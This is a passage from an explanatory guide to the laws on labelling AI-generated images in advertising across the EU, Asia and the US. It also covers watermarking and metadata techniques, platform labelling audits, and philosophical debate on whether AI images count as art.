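In the uncertain case, the Commission's example suggests that no label is necessary, because the picture misleads nobody about the product. But the guidelines also say that authenticity includes how a picture was made, and a viewer who mistakes the image of the bottle for a photograph is wrong about that. The first reading seems better, because otherwise the example's reference to misleading people about the product would be unnecessary. However, the guidelines don't bind judges, and only the EU's Court of Justice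 can settle the point.

The phrase "more appealing" also causes difficulty, because advertising photographers routinely make products look appealing. The duty under Article 50 depends on the use of AI as well as on deception, so a photographer who props up a burger with cardboard has no duty to label the image, but an advertiser who gets the same improvement from an image model may have one.

The Commission says that a labelled deep fake can still be unlawful as misleading advertising, and EU consumer law banned misleading product pictures long before the AI Act. If the lemonade in a generated image has a richer colour than the real drink, the company should therefore correct the colour, not just label the image.

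### Editing and art

The provider's duty to mark images does not apply when its tool only does standard editing or leaves the user's material substantially unchanged. The European Commission lists cropping, small colour corrections, sharpening, removing red-eye and filling in the edges to fit a different format as standard editing. A tool must mark the result if it inserts or removes people or objects in a way that changes the meaning, replaces a face, or alters someone's body shape or skin colour, for example when a retailer uses it to slim a photographed model.

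Minor edits don't turn a photograph into a deep fake. Removing a passer-by from the background of an advertisement, or replacing the background for purely aesthetic reasons, is normally harmless. The same changes to a news photograph might mislead readers, so they could require a label.

A lighter rule covers deep fakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose them, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for example in the notes beside an exhibited picture. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that disclosing them only in a film's end credits is too late.

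The Commission accepts that some advertisements may qualify for this lighter rule, but it excludes content that is exclusively commercial and recognisable as such. It gives the example of a realistic synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product only to show how it works. A surreal perfume film with a digital replica of a dead actor would have a fair chance of qualifying, but a picture in an online shop would have very little.

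### Dates, fines and the Code of Practice

The duty to add visible labels had no grace period, but the European Commission confirms that providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Jarovsky (2026) reported on the day that this period had ended, in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

Images generated before 2 August need no label, even if the advertiser keeps using them. A retailer with AI pictures from July therefore has good reason to save proof of when it made them. The Commission encourages companies to label old deep fakes anyway, but doesn't expect them to change packaging they have already printed.

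Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who suspects a violation may complain to them.

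Spain's government approved a draft law in March 2025 that would set the national penalties. Failing to label a deep fake would be a serious offence, with fines of €500,000 to €7.5 million or 1% to 2% of worldwide turnover. The draft mentions both real and non-existent people, which is consistent with the Commission's reading of "existing". Article 50 applies directly in Spain whether or not parliament passes the bill.

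Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Providers that sign it promise to mark images that go online with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and to offer a free detector. Orrick points out that this exceeds the guidelines, which allow a single technique. Signatories must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027.

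Deployers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* promise to use a visible label built around the capital letters "AI". They may use their own design or one of the three versions of the EU icon that the code offers. The label must be on the image itself, where nothing covers it, and viewers must be able to notice it without clicking. Adding "generated" or "modified" is optional.

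By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Getty Images, the advertising group Dentsu, several McCann agencies and the jeweller Bulgari. Adobe and Midjourney were not on the list. A company that does not sign is not in breach, but it has to explain its own method of complying and can expect more questions from regulators. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

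### China, South Korea and India

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require an explicit label that people can see and an implicit label, stored in the file's data, that identifies the content as AI-generated and includes the name of the service that made it. Under a national standard, the visible text on an image must include "AI" and a word for "generated" or "synthetic", and its height must be at least 5% of the image's shortest side. On a 1,000 by 1,500 pixel image, the text must be at least 50 pixels tall.

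Image services add the labels, and platforms check uploads for them. A user who publishes a generated picture online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. A service may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a log for at least six months. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label. The Measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws.

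South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A company that provides a generative AI service must say that its output comes from AI. If the output is hard to distinguish from reality, users must be able to clearly recognise the notice, though the rule is looser for artistic work. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

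The Korean Act binds companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A clothing brand that makes a poster with somebody else's tool is generally only a user, so the Act does not require it to label the poster. In December 2025 the government announced a plan to fill this gap by changing the law on online services. Anyone who posts AI-made photos or videos as advertising would have to label them, and platforms would have to check that advertisers do. Advertisers should confirm whether the change is in force before starting a Korean campaign.

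India's amended IT rules took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover AI-made content that depicts a person or an event and that people would probably take for real, but not routine editing. Services that let people create such content must label it prominently and add lasting metadata. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer and label the upload if it is. A service that doesn't comply can lose its legal protection against claims over what users post. The definition mentions people and events but not objects, so a generated picture of a bottle on a table probably falls outside it.

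### California and New York

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in every image, offer users the option of a visible one and provide a free detector. The law doesn't require advertisers to show the visible disclosure. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, when the EU's rules also start, and added duties for large platforms from 2027. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

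Since 9 June 2026, New York has required anyone who produces an advertisement with a "synthetic performer" to disclose this conspicuously, if they actually know about it. A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure that gives the impression of a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real performer. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Advertisements for films, television programmes and games are exempt if the figure appears in the same way in the work itself. The law doesn't apply to generated products, animals or landscapes.

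### Advertising law without a label

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, including advertisements that would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decision to buy. It does not require a label on every AI image.

The leading case on fake pictures in advertising is *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965). A television commercial for a shaving cream appeared to show a razor shaving sandpaper clean, but the "sandpaper" was sand on a sheet of plexiglass. The Supreme Court held that the commercial was deceptive because it offered viewers false proof. The Court said an advertiser could still film mashed potato in place of ice cream, which melts under studio lights, as long as the potato wasn't used as proof of the ice cream's texture. By the same reasoning, an advertiser could use an AI-generated beach as the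 background for a sun cream, but a generated "before and after" picture would be deceptive because it offers false proof that the product works.

Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned testimonials from people who don't exist. An advertiser that puts "I wore this coat all winter" beside an AI-generated image of a woman may break that rule, and labelling the image as AI-generated wouldn't help much.

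In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry's self-regulator, applies a code that forbids materially misleading advertisements but does not require advertisers to disclose AI use. In 2011 the ASA banned a Lancôme foundation advertisement with Julia Roberts because the company couldn't show that retouching had not exaggerated the product's effect. The same reasoning applies to an AI-generated face. The ASA can order an advertisement withdrawn but cannot fine anyone. The Competition and Markets Authority, a government body, has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices since April 2025.

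| Law or rule | Who must act | Images covered | Form | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Provider of the tool | Nearly all AI-generated or substantially altered images | Machine-readable mark | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Deployer | Deep fakes | Visible label at first exposure | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
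| Spain, draft law | Deployer | Deep fakes | As in the EU | Draft of March 2025 | €500,000 to €7.5 million, or 1–2% of turnover |
| China, labelling measures | Image services, platforms and users who publish | Most generated images online | Visible text and file metadata | 1 September 2025 | Under other laws |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies that offer AI services | Generated output, with a clearer notice if it looks real | Notice or label | 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
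| India, IT rules | AI tools and platforms | Realistic people and events | Prominent label and metadata | 20 February 2026 | Loss of protection from liability |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users | All images from their systems | Hidden mark; visible label optional for the user | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
| New York, synthetic performers | Producer of the advertisement | Computer-made human performers | Conspicuous disclosure | 9 June 2026 | $1,000, then $5,000 |
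| US, FTC | Advertiser | Misleading images of any kind | None prescribed | Long-standing | Orders; fines for breaking specific rules |
| UK, ASA code | Advertiser | Misleading images of any kind | None prescribed | Long-standing | Withdrawal; fines only from other bodies |

### One fashion model in five cities

Suppose a clothing brand generates a photorealistic image of a woman who resembles nobody in particular. She wears the brand's new coat, which the image shows accurately. The brand uses the image on its website, on social media and on street posters.

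In Paris, the picture is almost certainly a deep fake, because the Commission counts realistic AI-made personas as persons and most viewers would take her for a real model. An ordinary fashion advertisement is probably too commercial to qualify for the artistic rule, so the website picture and the poster both need a visible label. "IA", the French abbreviation, is safer than "AI", because French law requires advertising to be in French and the code of practice allows for such national rules. Since 2017, France has also required the notice "Photographie retouchée" where software has made a real model look thinner or heavier, but a wholly generated woman probably falls outside that rule. A brand that pays influencers to post the picture should also check France's 2023 influencer law, which introduced the notice "Images virtuelles" for AI-made faces and bodies.

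In Shanghai, the online picture needs visible text such as "AI生成" ("AI-generated") in letters of the required size, and the hidden label must stay in the file. The brand must also declare the picture as AI-generated when it uploads it. The Measures concern online services, so it is less clear that they cover a printed poster. Printing the labelled version is the safest course.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the company that runs the image tool to give notice that the output is AI-generated. A brand that uses the tool has no such duty under the Act unless it offers customers an AI service, such as a virtual fitting room. If the government's advertising plan has become law, the brand must also label the online picture. Labelling it from the start takes little work and avoids having to replace it later.

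In New York, the advertisement must conspicuously disclose the synthetic performer. The statute prescribes no wording, so "This model was created with AI" beside the performer should be enough. The definition includes purely visual performances, so few brands will want to risk arguing that a woman standing still in a coat isn't performing. If the woman looked like a real model, the brand would need that model's consent even with a label.

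In London, the picture needs no label as long as it doesn't mislead buyers. The brand's main risk is misrepresenting the coat. A generated picture can make cheap cloth hang like heavy wool, and the Advertising Standards Authority could uphold a complaint about that even if the caption said the model was artificial. If the brand also aims its website at French or German customers, it must follow the EU rule for them.

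A single version for all five cities would carry a visible notice in the local language, at the size the Chinese standard requires, saying that AI generated the model. It would also keep the hidden marks in the file. This would be more than London requires, and possibly more than Seoul requires.

### Objections and answers

Critics often complain that hidden marks don't help the people who see the picture. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the EU's approach "Machine-Only Transparency" because somebody who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The European Commission answers that, for hidden marks, "first exposure" means the moment when a person opens a detector to check a picture, which strains the meaning of the words. The better answer is that deep fakes also need a visible label. But that duty binds only professional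 users, so Ball is right about pictures that private individuals make and share.

Companies have objected to the cost and the timing. The Commission accepts that providers may take the cost of marking into account, and it exempts some technical output that never leaves a company. The complaint about timing is fair. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, noted in late June that the guidelines existed only in draft. The final text, which contains the product-picture examples that advertisers most needed, is dated 20 July, 13 days before the duties began. Advertisers did not get the four extra months given to providers of older systems.

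Some in advertising argue that labelling an AI image is pointless when the AI changes nothing that matters to the buyer, and the ASA largely agrees. It advises advertisers to consider whether people would be misled without a disclosure, and then whether a disclosure would clear up the problem or merely contradict the picture. This approach targets harm more precisely than a general duty to label, but it relies on advertisers to judge their own pictures, and viewers who don't suspect that the person pictured is artificial are unlikely to complain.

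India's draft rules of October 2025 would have required a label covering at least 10% of the image. Technology companies objected that this was unworkable, and the government dropped the figure, keeping only the requirement that the label be prominent. Digital rights groups feared that platforms would delete lawful posts to protect themselves. The government did little to address that concern, and the final rules cut the time platforms have to obey an official removal order from 36 hours to three.

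South Korean start-ups said they could not prepare in time, and the government responded with the grace period on fines. Civic groups criticised the Act for doing too little for people harmed by AI.

On 11 December 2025, the day New York's governor signed the law on synthetic performers, President Trump signed an order telling the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal any state law, so advertisers in New York must keep disclosing synthetic performers unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it.

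## How are AI-generated images marked in practice, and do the marks last?

Many large image services now embed both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in their output. The metadata can describe how the image was made, but a screenshot, a file conversion or an upload often removes it. The watermark usually survives such changes, but it shows only that a particular company's tool processed the image. Social networks have promised to turn these marks into visible labels. In a March 2026 audit by Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, the two best networks labelled 67% of the test items and Instagram labelled 14%.

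### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture, such as the date and the camera model. Anyone can change ordinary metadata without leaving a trace. Content Credentials prevent that by adding a digital signature. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and OpenAI. According to C2PA, a tool that supports it does the following:

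1. It writes statements about the file, called assertions, such as when the file was made, with what software, and whether a model produced it.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anything in the picture changes, and adds the hash to the statements.
3. It signs the whole bundle with a private key, a secret number that belongs to the signer.
4. It stores the signed bundle, called a manifest, in the file.

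To check the file, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. The two won't match if somebody has altered even one pixel since the file was signed. The software then tests the signature with the signer's public key and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

A valid credential proves that the signer made these statements about this exact picture, but not that they are true. C2PA doesn't judge their truth, so viewers have to decide whether to believe the signer, much as they would with a signed letter.

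When a designer combines several files into a poster, the poster's credential lists each file as an ingredient. Her software checks each ingredient's credential as she adds it and records the result. Other people usually can't repeat that check from the finished poster, because it doesn't include the original files.

The statement about AI uses the "digital source type" field from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The field has separate values for camera photos, pictures made by a trained model, and composites that include model-made material. Software can also write the field as ordinary unsigned metadata. Google has required this metadata since 2024 for generated product pictures in Merchant Center, its service for shop listings. An unsigned field is useful when everyone is honest, but anyone can delete or change it.

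### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in an image's pixels. The best documented is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

The system uses two neural networks, which the developers train together. An encoder adds a pattern to a finished picture by changing its pixels very slightly, and a decoder gives any picture a score that is high if the pattern seems to be present. In each round of training, the software marks some pictures, distorts marked and unmarked ones by cropping, compressing or recolouring them, and tests whether the decoder can tell them apart. It then adjusts both networks to reduce the errors, while limiting how different a marked picture may look from its original.

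The decoder's score is a matter of degree, so the developers have to choose a threshold above which the software reports a watermark. A low threshold catches more marked pictures but wrongly flags more unmarked ones. The two rates are

detection rate = marked pictures flagged ÷ all marked pictures

false alarm rate = unmarked pictures flagged ÷ all unmarked pictures

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, using 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change. With the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of marks on average, and 99.72% when every change was as strong as the test allowed. The next best system scored 90.62% and 83.37%. Google was testing its own product, but it compared eight systems on the same pictures, which makes SynthID's lead fairly convincing.

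The result may be less reliable for packaging, since the test used photographs. Logos, flat colours and black-and-white drawings are harder to mark invisibly because they have little detail to hide the pattern in. A label with a plain yellow background might carry a weaker mark than a photograph of a beach.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% matters when many images are checked. If a marketplace checked a million unmarked product photographs and 10,000 marked pictures, it would flag nearly all the marked ones and about 1,000 of the unmarked ones, so about one flag in eleven would be wrong.

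Google's researchers also describe a way to avoid guessing in doubtful cases. The software compares a picture's score with the scores of unmarked pictures kept for the purpose:

p = (1 + unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + all the unmarked pictures)

If four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the poster, p is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.05%, so an unmarked poster would rarely score so high. The software makes a similar comparison with marked pictures. If the score fits both groups, or neither, the software can leave the result undecided.

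Google opened a public SynthID detector in October 2026. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Apple's models should follow "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). Google says more than 180 billion items carry SynthID marks (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*). The detector answers only "detected" or "not detected", so it presumably reports doubtful cases as "not detected". Google has published no accuracy figures for this public version.

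A detected watermark shows that a tool from one of these companies probably processed the image, but not how much the tool did. OpenAI warns that its mark can't distinguish a wholly generated picture from an edited upload, and that it doesn't establish authorship or ownership. If a shop asks ChatGPT to tidy the background of a real product photograph, the result can carry the same mark as a picture of an invented product. The mark would therefore be poor evidence in a copyright dispute over who made the picture.

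### Stored fingerprints

A company can also recognise its own output without putting anything in the file. It calculates a fingerprint of each picture it generates and keeps it in a database. The fingerprint is a list of numbers that stays nearly the same after small edits such as light cropping or compression, whereas a C2PA hash changes if a single pixel does. To check a picture, the company calculates its fingerprint and searches the database for a close match.

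Watermarks are more likely to miss a marked picture, while fingerprint searches are more likely to produce a false match. The problem grows with the database:

expected false matches = number of stored pictures × chance that any one matches by accident

If the chance of a false match were one in a billion, a search of ten billion pictures would return about ten false matches. They are probably more common for plain product pictures, since one white mug on a white background looks much like another. Storage is also expensive, so a company may delete older fingerprints, and a search will then miss those pictures. A match proves only that the picture closely resembles one the company stored.

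The techniques work better together. Under C2PA's standard, a watermark or fingerprint can point to an online copy of the credential, so software can still find it after the file has lost its own. Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a watermark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint, which would make a forged mark harder to pass off as genuine.

### When no mark turns up

A missing mark doesn't prove that an image is a photograph. The image may come from a tool that adds no mark, or from one whose marks the detector can't read. It may also be older than the marking system, or have lost its mark through ordinary editing. Google's detector covers four companies, and Midjourney isn't one of them. Many people also run image models on their own computers. OpenAI marks its images, but its help page lists exceptions for developers using gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5, two older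 models that it is about to retire.

Some services try to recognise unmarked AI images by looking for telltale patterns. Gowal and colleagues consider such detectors generally less reliable, and even a correct result doesn't identify which tool made the image.

People who try to defeat the marks often succeed. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the six.

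### From image generator to social network

Suppose the lemonade company's designer makes the fox in ChatGPT. The file she downloads has Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark, so at this point anyone can check where it came from.

She then opens the file in Photoshop, which can record her edits and list the fox as an ingredient if she has turned that feature on. If she pastes in a screenshot instead, the credential is lost. If she crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the credential may disappear or no longer match the picture. The watermark probably survives, though this is less certain if the fox fills only one corner of a poster. Google's researchers say that such "fractional" watermarks still need work.

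The agency exports the poster as a compressed JPEG, and the client's website makes smaller copies for phones. Either step can remove the metadata. Compression can also weaken the watermark, though the SynthID results suggest that one round rarely destroys it.

The company now uploads the poster to a social network. If the credential has survived, the network can read it and add a visible label. Most large networks then strip the metadata as they convert the file to their own format, according to the marketing firm Make Influence. They may do this to make files smaller and to protect users from revealing where they took a photograph. C2PA's specification can't prevent the loss because, as C2PA (2025) acknowledges, it defines how credentials work but not how companies use them.

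If a customer saves the fox image from the network and posts it elsewhere, the file they share therefore has at most a watermark. The next network can label it only if it checks for that watermark. A printed copy has no metadata.

The agency can't control most of these steps, but it can keep the original download, which holds the fullest record. OpenAI also advises business users to test sample files after editing, conversion and publication to see which steps remove the marks.

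### How often platforms label test images

Platforms began promising automatic labels in 2024. That year TikTok became the first social network to support Content Credentials, according to Adobe (2024), and Meta joined C2PA's steering committee.

In October 2025, Indicator published the results of a three-week test of platforms' promises to label AI-generated content. It made 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own app.

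The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* describes a smaller test from the same year. Most of the eight services removed or ignored the video's metadata. Only YouTube told users that the video was fake, and its notice was hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*. The test used one video, so it is weak evidence of how often platforms fail, but it shows how eight services handled the same file.

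Indicator repeated its audit in early 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Test items labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Results depended on the tool that made the item, the upload device and the platform. IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item from OpenAI, whereas Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own meta.ai. These results suggest that the labelling systems can work well when the marks are present, and that much of the failure happens when the image is made.

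Both audits tested new files that the auditors had generated themselves, so there was no doubt which items were AI-made. The research group AI Forensics instead looked at what users find in search results. Among the posts it judged to contain AI imagery, about half on TikTok and 23% on Instagram had a label. The Instagram figure is very rough because it comes from only 13 posts, about three of which had labels.

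All these tests took place before the EU's labelling rules began to apply in August 2026. The platforms may have improved since then, and a new audit would be needed to find out.

### What platforms and shops ask users to declare

Because automatic labels are unreliable, many services also ask uploaders whether an image is AI-generated. Their rules differ a good deal and change often, so an agency should check them before each campaign.

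| Service | What the uploader must do | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Declare realistic AI video and audio; Meta looks for marks in still images | "AI info" |
| TikTok | Label realistic AI-generated content | A label from the creator or from TikTok |
| YouTube | Declare realistic altered or synthetic material in videos | A notice in the description, or on the video for sensitive subjects |
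| Pinterest | Nothing in most cases; Pinterest uses metadata and its own detectors | "AI modified" |
| Amazon | Declare AI images in self-published books; show the real product accurately in shop listings | No general AI notice |
| Etsy | Say in the item's description that AI helped to make it | The description |
| Steam | Describe AI-generated material in a game and its marketing | A statement on the game's shop page |
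| Shutterstock | Contributors may not submit AI-generated images | Labels on images from its own generator |

Like the stock picture of a wolf on Sarah J. Maas's book cover, a generated picture of an explosion in Gaza reached readers without an AI notice. Adobe Stock had sold it as AI-made, but small websites published it in 2023 without saying so.

Online advertising has separate rules. In July 2026 Google added an AI label setting to five of its advertising products. It also added a panel for viewers called "How this ad was made". According to PPC Land, the advertiser, rather than the website showing the ad, has to make the declaration.

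Some platforms do more than label AI-generated content. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that LinkedIn recommends posts less often if its software classes them as "AI slop", meaning careless mass-produced material. An advertiser whose picture is mistaken for slop may reach fewer people.

### Real photographs with an AI label

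Platforms can also label real photographs as AI-made. In May 2024 Meta began adding "Made with AI" to images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads whose metadata indicated the use of AI. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on one of his pictures of a basketball game and suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it. Other photographers got the label after using an AI tool to remove a speck.

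The metadata recorded that somebody had used an AI feature, but Meta labelled the picture as made by AI. In July 2024 it changed the label to "AI info". That September it moved the label into the post's menu for images that people had only edited with AI, and kept it in plain view for images it identified as generated.

This was fairer to photographers but gave viewers less information. A photograph with a speck removed and one with a person added could now both have a notice that few people would open.

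### The advertising industry's framework

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) is the American trade association for online advertising. IAB (2026) launched a voluntary framework for disclosing AI in January, and it published a second version on 18 August. The test is whether the use of AI creates a material risk of misleading consumers about what is authentic, factual or made by a human. PPC Land describes how the new version applies this to particular advertisements:

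- A furniture shop that generates its pictures without photographing the sofa or the room needs a label.
- A supplement company that puts a real product photograph on a generated kitchen background doesn't.
- A photorealistic AI influencer needs a label, but an animated gecko doesn't.
- Removing safety equipment from a filmed car stunt doesn't need a label, because film-makers have long done this with ordinary visual effects.

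The lemonade fox would probably need no label, as under EU law. A realistic bottle generated from a prompt would apparently need one, however much the designer edited it afterwards and even if it matched the real bottle exactly. That is hard to reconcile with the general test, since an exact picture misleads nobody about the product. But an agency can apply this rule without arguing about how exact the picture is.

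The label may be the words "AI-generated" or a single-colour sparkle symbol, placed near the image where possible. The words are the better choice, because many apps already use a sparkle to advertise their AI features, and a viewer could easily mistake it for decoration. The framework also adds two fields to Content Credentials that record whether the advertisement needed a label and whether it got one.

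IAB argues that labelling everything would teach people to ignore labels. It also cites a study in which disclosure reduced clicks on advertisements. IAB's members earn money from those clicks, so it has an interest in fewer labels, but its worry about overuse is reasonable. In a March 2026 survey, 72% of advertisers wanted industry standards for disclosure, but only 17% thought that every use of AI needed one.

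The IAB's framework is looser than EU law in some cases. It doesn't require a label when a living celebrity has authorised a digital double for an ordinary endorsement, an exemption EU law lacks. The IAB tells advertisers to follow the stricter rule wherever one applies.

The advertiser remains responsible for labelling, though it may share that responsibility with its agency. If it relies on a platform to turn its metadata into a visible label and the platform doesn't, the advertiser hasn't complied. This is a risk because platforms mostly label advertisements made with their own tools, not finished files from an agency. An advertiser that needs a visible label should therefore put the words in the picture before uploading it.

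## Are AI-generated images art, and do people value them less?

Philosophers have never agreed on a definition of art. The main theories depend on what a person did or on how other people treat the result, and none depends on the tool alone. Under several of them, a fox generated from a prompt for a lemonade poster isn't art, but under some of those, a fox that an illustrator drew to order isn't art either. There is clearer experimental evidence on whether people value AI-generated images less. People are only slightly better than chance at telling well-chosen AI-generated pictures from human ones, and they like the AI-generated ones about as much when they don't know the source. They rate the same picture lower when it is labelled as AI-generated, slightly for beauty and liking, and more for skill, meaning and price.

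### Expression and intention

In *The Principles of Art* (1938), the Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood separated art from craft. He held that a craftsman knows what he wants to make before he makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* gives the example of a carpenter who draws up a plan for a table and then builds it. In Collingwood's view, an artist starts with a feeling she doesn't yet understand and finds out what it is by painting it. She can't plan the painting, because planning it would require her to understand the feeling already.

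By this test a commercial illustration is mostly craft. The drinks company wants buyers to feel refreshed, and its agency knows that before anyone starts drawing. Collingwood distinguished expressing an emotion from arousing one in an audience, and advertisers try to arouse them, so the hand-drawn fox fails the test as well as the generated one.

A designer who types a prompt doesn't know exactly what image she will get, so prompting looks less like carpentry than drawing to a brief does. But waiting to see what a random number generator produces isn't the same as working out a feeling, which is what Collingwood thought artists do. Someone who revises a generated picture for weeks because it doesn't yet look the way a bereavement felt might be making art in his sense. Critics object that a work can be both craft and art, and the many admired altarpieces painted to order support them. Collingwood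 did list six marks of craft, none of them strictly necessary, so his distinction allows an activity to be more or less of a craft.

In *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018), Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist at Adobe, argues that art is a social act, like giving a gift, and that only beings we treat roughly as persons can perform it. On this view, the Grand Canyon is beautiful but isn't art, because nobody is communicating anything through it. Skill at making dazzling patterns doesn't make a program an artist, and a child's drawing counts as art even if it is clumsy.

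Hertzmann tests this with an imaginary program, the "Intent Machine", which invents its own intentions, pays people online to turn them into pictures, keeps the best results and writes artist's statements for them. He expects viewers would still credit the person who built the program. He allows that people might one day accept an AI system as an artist if they came to see it as a social being.

On this view the lemonade fox can be the designer's art, with the model as her tool, because Hertzmann requires little of human artists. His artists include a painter who paints the same landscape for tourists every year. But he wrote before text-to-image services were common, and his examples of computer art involve people who wrote the software, adjusted it or controlled it directly. A designer who types one sentence does much less. His theory rules out the model as the artist without showing that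 the designer is one. She may be closer to a customer, as the U.S. Copyright Office thinks.

### What an art world accepts

In 1964 Andy Warhol exhibited plywood boxes painted to look like the cardboard cartons in which shops received Brillo soap pads. The philosopher Arthur Danto noted in *The Artworld* (1964) that Warhol's boxes looked much the same as the cartons but cost about two thousand times as much. The material couldn't explain the difference, because the Brillo company could have switched to plywood without making art, and Warhol could have used cardboard and still made art. Handwork couldn't explain it either, since Warhol could have exhibited a real carton.

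Danto concluded that a theory of art, together with the history that makes sense of it, distinguishes an artwork from an ordinary object that looks the same. He called this setting the artworld. He imagined a visitor who looks at an abstract painting and insists that he sees only black and white paint. The visitor sees everything that anyone could point to, but he lacks the background that lets other people see the paint as a painting.

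The fox on a lemonade bottle is like the carton in the stockroom. If an artist hung the designer's thirty-nine rejected foxes in a gallery as a work about advertising, they could become art without any change to the images. Whether a model or a person drew them might affect what the work was about, but it wouldn't determine whether the work was art.

George Dickie, another American philosopher, developed a similar idea in the 1970s. He defined a work of art, roughly, as an artefact that somebody acting on behalf of the art world has put forward for appreciation. Some AI-generated images easily meet this standard. Christie's has auctioned them, and the Gagosian gallery has exhibited a series that the film director Bennett Miller made with DALL·E 2. Critics call the definition circular, because it defines art in terms of the art world, which is itself defined in terms of art. Neither Dickie's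 definition nor Danto's account of the Brillo boxes depends on whether the work is any good, so a company learns very little about its poster by finding out that it could qualify as art.

Members of the public seem to accept AI-generated images as art too, though less readily. C. Blaine Horton and two colleagues at Columbia Business School asked about this in one of the six experiments in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*. Of the participants who saw only pictures labelled as AI-made, 87% counted the vast majority of them as art. People who saw the same pictures without labels were more likely to count them as art.

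### Art as many small choices

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) defines art by the number of choices behind it. He estimates that a writer makes about ten thousand choices in a ten-thousand-word story, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The model has to fill in the rest, either by averaging the choices that other people made, which gives bland results, or by imitating one person's choices, which gives derivative ones. Chiang thinks the same applies to pictures, although a painter's choices are harder to count.

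The fox fits this account well because the designer's prompt left the model to decide the angle of the ears, the weight of the line and the grip of the paw on the glass. Chiang argues that small decisions like these matter as much as the large ones, and that artistry lies in how the two fit together.

Chiang allows an exception. Bennett Miller generated more than a hundred thousand images to get the twenty in his exhibition, revising them repeatedly with detailed instructions, and Chiang would call a person who worked like that an artist. But he suspects that Miller was using DALL·E in a way it wasn't meant to be used, because companies want to sell pictures that take little effort, and Miller said later versions didn't give him comparable results. This part of Chiang's case is weaker now that companies sell inpainting tools to people who want to work region by region, as Kent Keirsey did.

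Defenders of AI work attack Chiang's definition of art. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, objects that Chiang leaves no room for the many ways people might use the technology, and points out that cameras automated realistic painting. Chiang had already addressed the comparison with photography, arguing that people came to see it as an art once they noticed how many choices a photographer makes, and that people make far fewer when they type into a text box. The writer Tim Boucher, in *Yes, AI makes "Art"*, more bluntly calls the definition too vague to exclude anything.

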